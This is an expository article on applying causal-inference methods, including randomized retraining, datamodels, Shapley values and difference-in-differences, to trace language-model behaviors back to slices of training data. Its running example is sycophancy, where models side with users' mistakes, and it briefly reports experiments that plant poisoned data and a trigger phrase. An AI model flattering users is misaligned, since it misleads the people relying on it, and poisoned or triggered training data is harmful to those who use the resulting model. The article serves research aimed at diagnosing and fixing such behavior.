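# Treatment-effect methods for tracing changes in a model's behavior to its training data

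## Training data as a treatment: the question and the terms

Training-data attribution means estimating how much given training examples contributed to a model's output or behavior. Developers of large language models want such estimates to help them decide which part of a dataset to fix when, for example, a model flatters its users or refuses harmless requests. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) splits every attribution question into the behavior to explain, the training entity that might explain it, and the measure of influence that connects them. The entity can be as small as a token (a word or a piece of one) or as large as a domain of text. Developers often care about an entity between these sizes called a slice, which is a set of examples that share a property such as a source, a topic or a style.

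Statisticians ask questions of the same form about medicines and policies. They compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and they have developed matching, instrumental variables, difference-in-differences and double machine learning for cases where nobody ran the ideal experiment. To apply these methods to a model, we take the training data as the treatment and the model's behavior as the outcome. This requires care, mainly because training examples all go into one model, whereas the patients in a medical study remain separate people.

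### From examples to behavior

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus, a stage called pretraining. Developers then adapt it. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train the model to imitate example replies by adjusting its parameters to make those replies more probable. Preference training uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two replies, one of which a person or another model has marked as preferred. Some developers use the pairs to fit a reward model, which scores replies, and then train the language model by reinforcement learning to produce replies that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other without using a reward model. The type of training matters for attribution because a preference pair trains the model on the difference between two replies, rather than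 toward a single reply as an SFT example does. A pair in which both replies flatter the user may therefore teach very little flattery.

The source of a behavior is hard to guess from reading the data. One example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with its user whether or not the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) graded the replies in three preference datasets and found the preferred ones only somewhat more validating on average, even though people often like replies that agree with them. Ties were common, and the largest margins often came where agreement was appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured three families of open models after each training stage. On one of its benchmarks, the OLMo 3 model gained 8.0 points of sycophancy from SFT, 2.2 from DPO and 11.7 from a final stage of reinforcement learning. These are before-and-after differences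 for whole stages in one fixed order, so they don't show which examples within a stage mattered, but they do make it unsafe to assume that the preference pairs, the obvious candidate, caused the sycophancy.

In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a model on 10,000 preference pairs. In 600 of them, the slice being studied, the preferred reply agrees with a user's mistake. The model agrees with users' mistakes 24% of the time after training on all the pairs and 18% of the time after training on only the other 9,400, so the effect of the slice is 6 percentage points. Both figures are averages over many runs with different random seeds, which set chance elements of training such as the order of the data. Saying that the slice caused the behavior means only that the model agrees with mistakes more often than it would have without the slice, though it would still do so fairly often.

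### Potential outcomes and what they assume

The formal version rests on potential outcomes, a notation that the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) traces to Neyman in 1923. Every unit (the thing that one treats and measures) has two of them. If the unit is a training run, *Y*(1) is the agreement rate that the run would produce with the slice and *Y*(0) the rate without it. The effect for that run is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0), and the average treatment effect is the mean over runs:

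$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[Y(1) - Y(0)] = 24\% - 18\% = 6 \text{ points}.$$

*Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) applies the same definition to whole training stages and repeats the classical difficulty that an observer sees only one of the two outcomes for a given unit. This limit is permanent for a patient, but a developer can train again to observe the missing outcome. Retraining is expensive, though, and the second run will differ from the first by chance as well as because of the slice.

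The effect of training data also depends on how the model is trained. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) defines a "recipe-specific" treatment effect, where the recipe is everything controllable, including the architecture, the optimizer and the rest of the data. The same 600 pairs might add 9 points to a small base model and 3 to a large one (invented numbers again). These are conditional effects, which are averages within a subgroup of units. With equal numbers of small and large models, the overall average is 6 points, but a developer who works only with large models should use the 3-point effect.

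*Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest case for thinking this way. It argues that many decisions in model development are causal questions, even though developers usually settle them by prediction or trial and error. In its framework, there is a context *X*, a choice *A* and an outcome *Y*, and the question is what *Y* would have been under a different *A*. For pretraining, *A* is the proportion of each source in the mixture and *Y* is how the model performs afterward. For a safety audit, the question is which part of the pipeline caused a harmful output. The clearest example is a router, a program that sends each user's query to one of several models. If the router sends harder queries to the larger model, the logs can make that model look worse than it is. The paper is a research agenda that describes where causal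 methods might apply and which problems remain open. It does not test whether any of these methods recovers the effect of a slice of training data.

The router's logs are misleading because of a confounder, something that affects both the treatment and the outcome. In training, a confounder affects both which data developers use and how the model behaves. Suppose the developer in the running example adds the 600 pairs in the same month as a switch to a new base model, because a new product deadline prompted both. Comparing the old model with the new one would then mix the effects of the two changes. Real projects often make several changes at once, for good engineering reasons. In *Learning When to Withdraw* (2026), a study of fine-tuned language agents, the second version of the training data changed at least half a dozen things, including the number of steps per scenario and the share of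 scenarios that contain a repair. Because of this, and because each version had only one seed, the paper does not attribute the difference in results to any single change.

Identification means showing that the available data, under stated assumptions, determine the estimand, the exact quantity one wants. It comes before any question of sample size. Frauen and colleagues give the example of an automated judge that favors long answers. If no unbiased human ratings exist, scoring more answers only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Similarly, if every archived run in the running example that used the 600 pairs also used a second batch from the same annotation contractor, even a thousand such runs could not separate the effect of the pairs from that of the batch.

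That archive also lacks overlap, the condition that comparable units exist both with and without the treatment. Formally, the probability of treatment given a unit's measured features, P(*A* = 1 | *X*), must lie strictly between 0 and 1. Overlap is harder to achieve when one adjusts for more features. An archive may contain many runs with the slice and many without it, but no run from the past year that used a large base model without the slice.

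The expression *Y*(1) assumes that "with the slice" means one definite thing, an assumption statisticians call consistency. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a reason to doubt it. The paper measures how often a model abandons a correct answer after the user objects, across 1,000 multiple-choice questions and 11 wordings of the objection. It finds that the choice of teacher model, which generates the preference data, can make the model do this more often, even when the data are neutral in content. Two slices that look alike to a human reader could therefore be different treatments, and a slice with no flattery in it could still make the model flatter users more.

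### Interference

The notation *Y*(1) and *Y*(0) also assumes that a unit's outcome depends only on its own treatment. Vaccines break this assumption because one person's vaccination also protects the neighbors. Statisticians call this spillover interference. It always arises when the units are training examples, because training on one example changes the parameters through which the model processes every other. An example's outcome therefore depends on the whole list of treatments, *Y*ᵢ(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ). *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) handles this by defining the effect of including one data point while all the others stay as they happened to be assigned. That is a sensible quantity, but it varies with which other data points are included in training.

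How much interactions between training examples matter depends on the experiment. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, ran ten experiments inside a single pretraining run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, altering 1.8% of its data in total. One experiment added facts about fictional entities, another leaked benchmark answers, and a third planted a trigger phrase. They tested for interactions by continuing pretraining from existing checkpoints and found them negligible. But the ten experiments were mostly about unrelated things, and each had its own outcome. The 600 sycophantic pairs all teach the same behavior, so the effect of the slice need not equal the sum of its members' effects. If 300 pairs would have been enough to teach the behavior, removing any single pair has no measurable effect, and the 600 single-pair effects add up to roughly zero rather than 6 points.

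### Several effects of the same data

"The effect of these data" is an incomplete estimand because it doesn't specify what happens to the data in the alternative world. The running example has at least five candidate estimands.

| Change to the 600 pairs | Training set afterward | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | 9,400 pairs | How much did these pairs add to the rest? |
| Reweight | 10,000 pairs, 600 of them counting for more or less | How does the behavior respond to a larger or smaller dose? |
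| Relabel | 10,000 pairs, with the preference reversed in 600 | What if the annotators had chosen the other reply? |
| Rewrite | 10,000 pairs, with new replies to 600 prompts | How would the model behave if the same prompts had different replies? |
| Replace | 9,400 pairs plus 600 from elsewhere | How do these pairs compare with ordinary ones? |

The 6 points in the example are the effect of removal. Reversing the labels would probably lower agreement below 18%, because the 600 pairs would then train the model in the opposite direction. A developer who suspects that removing any 600 pairs would change the model should prefer replacement, which keeps the amount of training constant.

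*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point for attribution scores. It defines influence by a behavior measure, an intervention on the example, and a training process that turns the intervention into a new model. It then compares exact answers under different definitions, using a simple image classifier whose training objective has a single best solution, so approximation error cannot explain any disagreement. Removing an example and giving it extra weight produced different rankings of the most influential examples. Rankings based on a single gradient step were nearly uncorrelated with those based on full re-optimization, linearized for a tiny change in weight. Two attribution methods that disagree about a language model may therefore both be correct, because they may be estimating different kinds of influence.

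In language models, whether an effect is visible can depend on the choice of intervention. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They selected 2.5% of the SFT data for four open models using influence functions, which estimate from gradients and curvature how reweighting an example would change the model. They then retrained from the same base model with the data in the same order, after deleting the selected examples, doubling their weight or rewriting their replies. Deletion and doubling had unstable effects that sometimes went in the wrong direction. Rewriting the replies as abstentions reliably raised abstention, and rewriting them as answers lowered it, in both cases by more than the same edit to randomly chosen examples.

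A large effect from rewriting does not prove that the original replies caused the behavior, because rewriting adds new lessons to the dataset. It shows that those prompts are a good place to add them, which is useful to a developer who wants to repair the model. The weak results of deletion are the relevant evidence for explaining why the model behaves as it does.

Defining the alternative world also requires deciding how to treat chance. One can ask what the slice did in the run that produced the model now in use, or what it does on average over random seeds. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat each run as one draw from a distribution of possible models and ask how removing an example shifts the whole distribution, not only its mean. In a small regression problem they studied, the example with the largest effect on the distribution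 had only a modest effect on the mean; removing it mostly made the results of training more uncertain. An average effect of 6 points could likewise come from 6 points in every run, or from 12 in half of them and none in the rest. The same randomness makes influence scores harder to interpret, since people usually compute them from one trained model.

Reinforcement learning requires a further choice about how to define the effect of an example, because the model generates some of its own training data. Removing an early example changes the model, and so changes the replies it later produces and learns from. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, distinguishes replay, which keeps the later data fixed, from recollection, which lets the altered model gather new data. Rege constructs a toy case in which the two effects have opposite signs. The choice between them doesn't arise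 when DPO trains on a fixed file of 10,000 pairs, but it does when reinforcement learning uses a reward model fitted to those pairs.

### What counts as one observation

The running example has 10,000 pairs, but for this question it is a sample of one, because all the pairs share one final model with one rate of agreeing with mistakes. Testing that model on ten times as many questions would measure the rate more precisely but would not show what the rate would have been without the slice. Saving the model at intervals during training does not help much either. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats a training run from one seed as the unit of replication and counts checkpoints from the same run as repeated measurements of it. Estimating an effect requires a comparison from elsewhere, and there are three possible sources: outcomes specific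 to single examples, many released models, or many training runs.

Comparing examples within a training run takes the least compute, but it requires each example to have its own outcome. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) makes this comparison with 2,048 families of programming tasks, each of which depends on a private fact that a model cannot work out from the task. For each combination of base model and programming domain, Singh trained two adapters (small sets of extra weights on top of a fixed model), each on the facts for a different half of the families. Every family therefore has one score from an adapter trained on its fact and one from an adapter that was not. Training on the fact raised accuracy by 3.22 to 10.66 points, depending on the model and the domain. The relevant sample size is the number of families, which is over a thousand per comparison, even though each comparison uses only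 two adapters. The error bars leave out variation between training seeds because all the adapters used the same seed.

A general behavior can't be divided this way. Suppose the developer compares mistakes that appear in the 600 pairs with similar mistakes that do not, and finds that the model agrees with 27% of the first kind and 24% of the second (these figures are also invented). The 3-point gap measures how much more the model agrees with the mistakes it saw in training. The developer wanted to measure the interference itself, which is the rise from 18% to 24% on mistakes the model never saw, but that rise affects both groups and so cancels out of the comparison.

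Another approach is to compare released models, treating each as one observation. This requires no new training and uses full-sized models. But König and colleagues point out that few models are well documented, that developers often keep their data mixtures secret, and that calendar time confounds nearly everything, because newer models differ from older ones in architecture and in how closely their data resemble the benchmarks. Some companies test many variants in private and publish the best, which distorts the sample further. This approach can't be used for the 600 pairs unless several developers happened to train on them and said so.

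The remaining option, many runs with and without the slice, is the only one of the three that measures the 6 points directly. The number of runs needed depends on the noise between seeds, which can be large. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the seed. Two runs scored near 76 and the third 68.7, a wider gap than any change to the data or the recipe had produced in that study. The language of the model's written reasoning did not vary across the same runs, so the noise depends heavily on the behavior being measured. The study estimates that detecting a difference of 6.3 points would take about 11 runs per arm, and 3.2 points about 40. If agreement with users' mistakes were as noisy as that score, the developer would need roughly a dozen runs with the 600 pairs and a dozen without them to test this one slice.

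## Experiments that retrain on randomly chosen data

Suppose the developer pays for those two dozen runs. More runs don't remove confounding by themselves, but a coin toss does. If it decides which runs include the 600 pairs, the pairs have no systematic connection to the base model, the month or anything else, including factors that nobody recorded. Formally, the toss *A* is independent of *Y*(0) and *Y*(1), so

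$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid A=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid A=0] = \mathbb{E}[Y(1)] - \mathbb{E}[Y(0)] = \tau.$$

The developer can observe every quantity on the left-hand side. Random inclusion also ensures overlap, because every kind of run has a known chance of including the pairs and a known chance of omitting them. The argument does not depend on a theory of how training works, so researchers use retraining to check attribution methods that take less compute.

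To measure the effect of a single slice, a developer who can hold the rest of the recipe fixed can train with and without the pairs, so random inclusion isn't strictly necessary. It becomes much more useful when several slices vary at once. With five slices and a separate coin toss for each slice in each run, about half of the 24 runs include any given slice. The same 24 runs can then be used to estimate all five effects almost as precisely as five separate experiments with 120 runs in total. Each effect is averaged over runs with different combinations of the other slices, so it can differ from the effect of removing the slice from the full dataset.

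### Leaving out one example

Leave-one-out retraining removes a single example and trains again. If *U*(*S*) is the behavior of a model trained on dataset *S*, the effect of example *n* is *U*(*S*) − *U*(*S* ∖ {*n*}). This is the same kind of estimand as the 6 points, but for one example instead of 600. A single example's effect is hard to measure because it is tiny compared with the noise between seeds.

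*LoRIF* (2026) includes a leave-one-out experiment on GPT2-small with 50 randomly chosen training examples. For each of 50 seeds, the experimenters trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each lacked one of the chosen examples, for a total of 2,550 runs. Runs with the same seed shared their initial weights and data order, and removing an example only shrank its batch from eight examples to seven. Pairing runs this way can cancel part of the noise. Applying the same design to all 10,000 pairs in the running example would take about 500,000 runs.

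Mlodozeniec and colleagues ran a leave-one-out experiment on a small network without the pairing. The model's outputs had nearly the same distribution whichever example was removed. Predicted differences had a correlation close to zero with the measured ones until the researchers averaged over a very large number of seeds. Single examples therefore have measurable effects, at least in a small model, but a handful of runs is too few to detect them.

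Retraining with more random seeds does not solve the problem of redundant training examples. In *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) added poisoned images to CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs, to make a classifier mislabel certain pictures. They could then discard up to half of the training data at random without changing the wrong prediction. The leave-one-out effect of each image was therefore close to zero, even though the poisoned images together caused the error.

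### Regression on random subsets

Removing many examples at once makes the changes in behavior larger, and regression can then divide the changes among the examples. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained image classifiers on random subsets of the data and recorded each classifier's output on a given test image. They then fitted a linear formula, the datamodel, that predicts the output from the list of examples in the subset:

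$$\hat{U}(S) = \theta_0 + \sum_i \theta_i\, \mathbf{1}[i \in S].$$

The indicator **1**[*i* ∈ *S*] is 1 if the subset contains example *i* and 0 otherwise, and *θᵢ* is the estimated effect of that example. Each training run is a unit, and each example is a variable in the regression.

For example, a developer might have a fixed body of ordinary data and four extra preference pairs, A to D. For each of six training runs, the developer tosses a coin for every pair to decide whether to include it.

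| Run | Extra pairs included | Agreement with users' mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | 19% |
| 2 | A, C | 16% |
| 3 | B, D | 11% |
| 4 | A, C, D | 14% |
| 5 | B, C | 13% |
| 6 | D | 8% |

Comparing runs 2 and 4, which differ only in D, shows that D lowers agreement by 2 points. Run 6 then implies a rate of 10% with none of the four pairs. Run 3 then shows that B adds 3 points, run 1 that A adds 6, and run 2 that C adds nothing. Run 5 also fits these values. A regression finds all the values in one step by minimizing the squared errors.

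Simply comparing averages would have been misleading here. The three runs with C average 14.3% and the three without it average 12.7%, which suggests an effect of 1.7 points for a pair that has no effect. The difference arises because the coin flips happened to include A in two of the three runs with C. Such coincidences even out over many runs, and in a small sample the regression corrects for them, provided that the effects are additive.

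Noise is harder to deal with. If the sixth run had come out at 10% instead of 8% because of its seed, the estimates would be 5 points for A, 1.5 for B, −1 for C and −2.5 for D. Noise in one run changes all four estimates, and the true effects in this example are far larger than the effect of a single pair would be in practice.

Ilyas and colleagues dealt with noise by training 300,000 classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10, which was feasible because each took 17 seconds on one graphics processor. When they removed chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 images, the changes predicted from the fitted effects had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual changes. For half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 specific training images was enough to make the classifier mislabel the test image. They could use the same models for every test image because the random subsets don't depend on what is being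 measured. A developer could likewise measure flattery, refusals and verbosity on the same set of runs.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. They showed that a simple sum of effects can describe the training of a neural network surprisingly well, but no one can train a large language model 300,000 times. *DsDm* (2024), a paper on selecting training data, describes regression as the optimal way to estimate linear datamodels, but says it takes a lot of compute because it requires so many training runs.

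### The average marginal effect

Experiments with different subset sizes measure different effects, and can correctly give different results for the same training pair. Suppose that training pairs A and B teach the same lesson, so that either one adds 6 points and both together also add 6. Removing only A or only B from the full set changes nothing. If the developer includes each pair half of the time, A adds 6 points when B is absent and none when B is present, for an average of 3. If the developer includes each pair 90% of the time, the average is only 0.6.

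Lin and colleagues deal with this by averaging over subset sizes. They first draw an inclusion probability *p* from a chosen distribution 𝒫, then include every other example with probability *p*, and ask how much example *n* adds. The average marginal effect (AME) is

$$\text{AME}_n = \mathbb{E}_{p \sim \mathcal{P}}\; \mathbb{E}_{S \mid p}\big[\,U(S \cup \{n\}) - U(S)\,\big], \qquad n \notin S.$$

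If *p* is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, every subset size becomes equally likely, and the AME equals the Shapley value. This is a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort, and other researchers had already proposed it as a way to put a value on data. For *N* examples it is

$$\text{SV}_n = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{S \not\ni n} \binom{N-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big[\,U(S \cup \{n\}) - U(S)\,\big].$$

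In the redundant case, A and B each have a Shapley value of 3 points. Shapley values always sum to the total effect of all the data, here 6 points, while AMEs under other distributions need not. This makes Shapley values attractive for deciding how much to pay data suppliers. They are less clearly suited to a developer deciding what data to delete, because much of the Shapley value comes from training sets far smaller than the real one.

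Computing an exact Shapley value requires training a model on each of the 2^*N* possible subsets. Lin and colleagues use regression instead. When *p* is always one half, they code each example as +1 if the subset contains it and −1 if not, and the coefficient is half the example's AME. When *p* varies, they replace these codes with 1/(√*v* · *p*) and −1/(√*v* · (1 − *p*)), where *v* is the mean of 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)). This keeps the variables uncorrelated even though a large *p* makes all the examples more likely to be present together. Each coefficient then equals the AME divided by √*v*.

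Ordinary regression still needs at least as many runs as examples. To get by with fewer, Lin and colleagues assume sparsity, meaning that only *k* of the *N* examples have an effect and *k* is small. They fit the regression with LASSO, which penalizes the total size of the coefficients and so sets most of them to zero. With *M* runs, the error is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{k \log N}{M}},$$

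so the number of runs needed for a given accuracy grows as *k* log *N*. The logarithm arises for much the same reason that a well-designed series of yes-or-no questions can find one item among a million in about 20 steps. In one test, 50 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images were poisonous. Using about 12,500 models, the method found 54% of them, and 97% of the images it flagged were indeed poisoned.

Sparsity is a plausible assumption for poisoning, but a poor one for the 600 sycophantic pairs. With *k* = 600 and *N* = 10,000, even the smallest multiplier Lin and colleagues used in their main tests implies about 64,000 runs, more than six for every pair in the dataset. The log *N* rate greatly reduces the number of runs only when a behavior comes from a few examples rather than hundreds.

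Their extension to nested data sources is more promising for such cases. For instance, the data might come from several contractors, each employing many annotators. The experimenter includes each contractor with probability *p*₁ and then each annotator within the included contractors with probability *p*₂. A first regression estimates the effects of contractors. A second regression, using the same trained models, estimates the effects of annotators within only the contractors that the first one flagged. Lin and colleagues tested this on Amazon reviews from 300,000 users in 300 groups, with poisoned data in two of the groups. With about 1,500 models, the nested version found 60% of the poisoned sources within the groups with almost no false alarms, while the version without groups found none. A developer who only needs to know which contractor's data to fix can stop after the first regression.

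### Editing text and training again

Random subsets are most useful when nobody knows which examples matter. A researcher who has a hypothesis can edit the suspected text and train again. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rewriting History* with the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, whose developers published the training data in order along with intermediate checkpoints. They chose questions on which the model showed some behavior at a given checkpoint and found related documents in the batch of data just before it. They then changed those documents and repeated that stretch of training from the previous checkpoint, keeping everything else the same, including the order of the remaining documents.

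Their experiment on facts used statements such as "the capital of France is Paris". They selected facts that the model had just learned and replaced the documents that mentioned both Paris and France, which made up 0.5% to 4.7% of the batch. Accuracy on those facts fell but remained 31 to 67 points above the score from always guessing the most common answer. Learning stopped only when they replaced every document that mentioned either term, which made up 17% to 44% of the batch. Accuracy on other facts barely changed, so the drop wasn't just a result of general damage to the model. In the opposite experiment, moving relevant documents forward from the next batch made the model learn facts earlier, though not all of them.

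For multiple-choice questions, the experiments replaced the 1,000 documents that best matched each question according to a search engine, either BM25, which matches keywords, or DPR, which compares numerical representations of meaning.

| Questions | Model | Accuracy, original data | Keyword matches replaced | Meaning matches replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1B | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% |
| MMLU | 7B | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% |
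| OpenBookQA | 1B | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% |
| OpenBookQA | 7B | 78.0% | 65.3% | 70.0% |
| SciQ | 1B | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% |
| SciQ | 7B | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% |

Nadkarni and colleagues chose only questions that the original model answered correctly at that checkpoint, so its accuracy on them was necessarily 100%. Retraining on the same data gave 78% to 90% (middle column). They attribute the variation between identical runs to spreading the computation over several processors, and the original model must also have guessed some of the answers correctly by luck. Comparing the edited models with the original model instead of these control runs would have overstated the effect of the edits by 10 to 22 percentage points. The differences between benchmarks are hard to interpret because the edits replaced 10.5% to 21.3% of the documents for SciQ and only 3.5% to 6.6% for OpenBookQA.

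The experiment closest to a general behavior measured gender bias. Each test sentence mentions two professions and a pronoun, and the model must say which profession the pronoun refers to. Bias is the gap in accuracy between sentences that fit a stereotype and sentences that contradict it. Nadkarni and colleagues swapped the gender of the pronouns in documents that mentioned the relevant professions. The gap shrank in both models, more so in the smaller one. Swapping pronouns is a cleaner treatment than replacing documents because the topic and nearly all the words stay the same.

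None of these experiments chose documents at random. They show that the edited documents mattered, but not that every document with the same keywords would matter equally. They also cover only 150 to 500 steps early in training, and the effects may not last. Bordt and Pawelczyk found that their model largely forgot benchmark answers that had appeared four times in its pretraining data. At the end, its accuracy on those questions was about 1 point too high, compared with 19 points for questions whose answers had appeared 144 times.

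### Paying for enough runs

Chance variation affects the evaluation of other methods too. Researchers often score an attribution method by the correlation between its predictions and the results of retraining on random subsets, a measure called the linear datamodeling score. Noise in the retraining lowers this correlation even when the predictions are perfect. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) treats this as a case of measurement error, a problem that Spearman analyzed in 1904. Let λ be the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the real differences between subsets, and let each result be an average over *R* seeds. Then

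$$\rho_{\text{observed}} = \frac{\rho_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda / R}}.$$

With λ = 4, a perfect method would score only 0.45 with one seed per subset and 0.71 with four. A researcher can estimate λ by repeating some of the runs, then correct the score for noise instead of running enough seeds to average it away. The correction doesn't help a developer who wants the effect of one particular slice, because it doesn't make that estimate any less noisy.

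Working with slices of the data instead of single examples reduces the number of training runs far more. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe in *Olmix* how they chose the pretraining mixture for the Olmo 3 models. They train small models on random mixtures of *m* domains and then regress performance on the proportions. The number of runs they need grows only in proportion to *m*, and they recommend at least 3(*m* + 1), or 75 runs for 24 topics of web text. Their formula for the error on each task is *c* + exp(*A* · *p*), where *p* is the list of proportions, so the domains' effects multiply rather than add. Because the proportions must sum to one, more of one domain always means less of the others, so these experiments measure replacement rather than removal, in the terms used for the 600 pairs.

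Developers can also reduce the number of training runs by running several experiments inside one, as Bordt and Pawelczyk did, provided that the experiments don't interfere with one another. Their test for interactions detects interference where one would expect it. When they briefly trained a checkpoint on the answers to ARC-Easy, a science quiz, accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge rose by 6.2 points. Two slices of data that both teach a model to agree with its user would probably interfere in the same way, so the developer would have to vary them separately across runs.

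### From small models to large ones

The 75 runs in *Olmix* were feasible because each model had only 30 million parameters. Nearly all retraining experiments use small models to save compute, and they rely on the assumption that data that help a small model also help a large one.

Several recent studies have tested whether the effects of pretraining data on small models carry over to larger ones, with mostly encouraging results. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained models of different sizes on ten data distributions. The losses of 57-million-parameter models correlated strongly with those of 760-million-parameter models, even on tasks where the small models did no better than guessing. The correlation was weaker on two question-answering benchmarks, SQuAD and TriviaQA, especially for the smallest models. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in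 *DataDecide*, trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets. When they used 150-million-parameter models to compare two datasets, they picked the better one for a 1-billion-parameter model about 80% of the time. Some of the errors are probably due to noise, because the standard deviation between seeds reached 2 points for some datasets even at the larger size. Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation of about 0.9 between models with 15 million parameters or more and models with 1 billion, but only 0.73 for models with 1 million.

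Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, are more skeptical of the usual procedure, after more than 20,000 runs. They compared a web dataset with a version from which they had removed more duplicates, and a slight increase in the learning rate (the size of each training step) reversed which one was better. They explain this with the change in test loss after one step of size *η*:

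$$\Delta \ell_{\text{test}} \approx -\eta\, \nabla \ell_{\text{test}} \cdot \nabla \ell_{\text{train}} + \tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\, \nabla \ell_{\text{train}}^{\top} H\, \nabla \ell_{\text{train}}.$$

The first term measures how well training on the data moves the model in the direction that lowers the test loss. The second depends on *H*, the curvature of the test loss, and can reverse the ranking when *η* is large. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. This raised the rank correlation with larger, individually tuned models from below 0.75 to above 0.92. The lower rate works well for ranking datasets by loss, but it's doubtful that it works for a behavior like sycophancy, because a model whose weights barely change may not learn the behavior at all.

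There is evidence that some effects change with model size. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) finds that the best training mixture for larger models contains more knowledge-heavy text and less mathematics and code. In Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiments, leaked benchmark answers had a greater effect on larger models, and mathematics practice problems improved reasoning only in models with at least 546 million parameters. An experiment on only their smallest model, with 179 million parameters, would have wrongly suggested that the problems were useless.

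Nearly all of these studies concern pretraining and measure loss or benchmark accuracy, and most test only whether the ranking of datasets carries over from small models to large ones. A ranking can be perfect even when every estimated effect is wrong by a factor of three, as in the earlier hypothetical, where the 600 pairs added 9 points to a small model and 3 to a large one. The developer could reasonably use small models to decide which slices to investigate first, but would still have to retrain the full-sized model to find out how much of the flattery would disappear.

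## Before-and-after comparisons and cutoffs within one training run

Training on a text usually makes a model better at predicting that same text, and a developer can study this effect in the full-sized model without retraining it. Each text has its own outcome, so a single run contains a huge number of treated and untreated units. Researchers can compare them with designs that economists use to study policies when they have no experiment. Difference-in-differences compares how treated and untreated groups change over time. Regression discontinuity compares units just above and just below a cutoff that determines which units are treated.

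### Counterfactual memorization

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, used difference-in-differences to measure counterfactual memorization, the effect of training on a text on the model's ability to predict it. If the model trains on text *x* at step *g*, its memorization of the text at a later step *c* is

$$\tau_{x,c} = Y_c(x; g) - Y_c(x; \infty).$$

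Here *Y* is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the text, and ∞ means that the model never trains on that text. *Y* is measured in nats, and a gain of 1 nat multiplies the probability by about 2.7.

Nobody can observe the second term for a text in the training data. Earlier studies estimated it by training many models with and without the text. *TRAP* (2026), a paper on privacy, notes that two models trained on random halves of the data are enough for an unbiased estimate, but that the estimate from a single pair is noisy. Averages over many runs also describe what a training recipe tends to produce, whereas Lesci and colleagues wanted to know what one particular model had memorized. Another approach, which needs less computation, is to test whether the model can complete a passage word for word and assume that it could not do so without having trained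 on the passage. This assumption is reasonable for long and unusual passages, but not for short or predictable ones.

### Difference-in-differences, step by step

During training, a model works through the data in batches and updates its parameters after each one. Lesci and colleagues treat the texts in a batch as the treated group and the step as the date of treatment. The comparison group is held-out text, which the model never trains on. They score both groups at a checkpoint before the step and at another one after it. With invented log-likelihoods per token, the results might look like this:

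| Text | Before the step | After the step | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the batch | −2.10 | −1.70 | +0.40 |
| Held out | −2.12 | −1.90 | +0.22 |

The held-out text improves because the model is getting better at predicting language in general, and the text in the batch would have improved for the same reason. Subtracting one change from the other leaves 0.40 − 0.22 = 0.18 nats, which makes each token about 20% more probable. If *Ȳ* is a group's average, the estimator is

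$$\hat\tau_{g,c} = \big(\bar Y_c(g) - \bar Y_{g-1}(g)\big) - \big(\bar Y_c(\infty) - \bar Y_{g-1}(\infty)\big).$$

This estimate equals the average memorization of the batch only if two assumptions hold. The first, parallel trends, is that without training on the batch, the model would have improved as much on its text as on the held-out text. If it would have improved by 0.30 on the batch anyway, the true effect is only 0.10. Nobody can check this assumption directly after step *g*, because the model has already trained on the batch. Shuffling the data makes the assumption plausible, as long as the held-out text comes from the same sources. It would be a poor assumption if the developer saved mathematics for the end of training and held out ordinary web pages.

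The other assumption, no anticipation, is that training on the batch has no effect before it happens. A model can't prepare for its next batch, as people sometimes do for a new law, but the same text may have appeared earlier in training. The "before" measurement would then already include some memorization. Lesci and colleagues therefore end their main analysis after the first pass through the data.

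Under the no-anticipation assumption, −2.10 is a valid starting point for the untreated outcome. Under parallel trends, that outcome would then have risen by 0.22. The estimate of the missing counterfactual is therefore −1.88, and the observed −1.70 is 0.18 higher.

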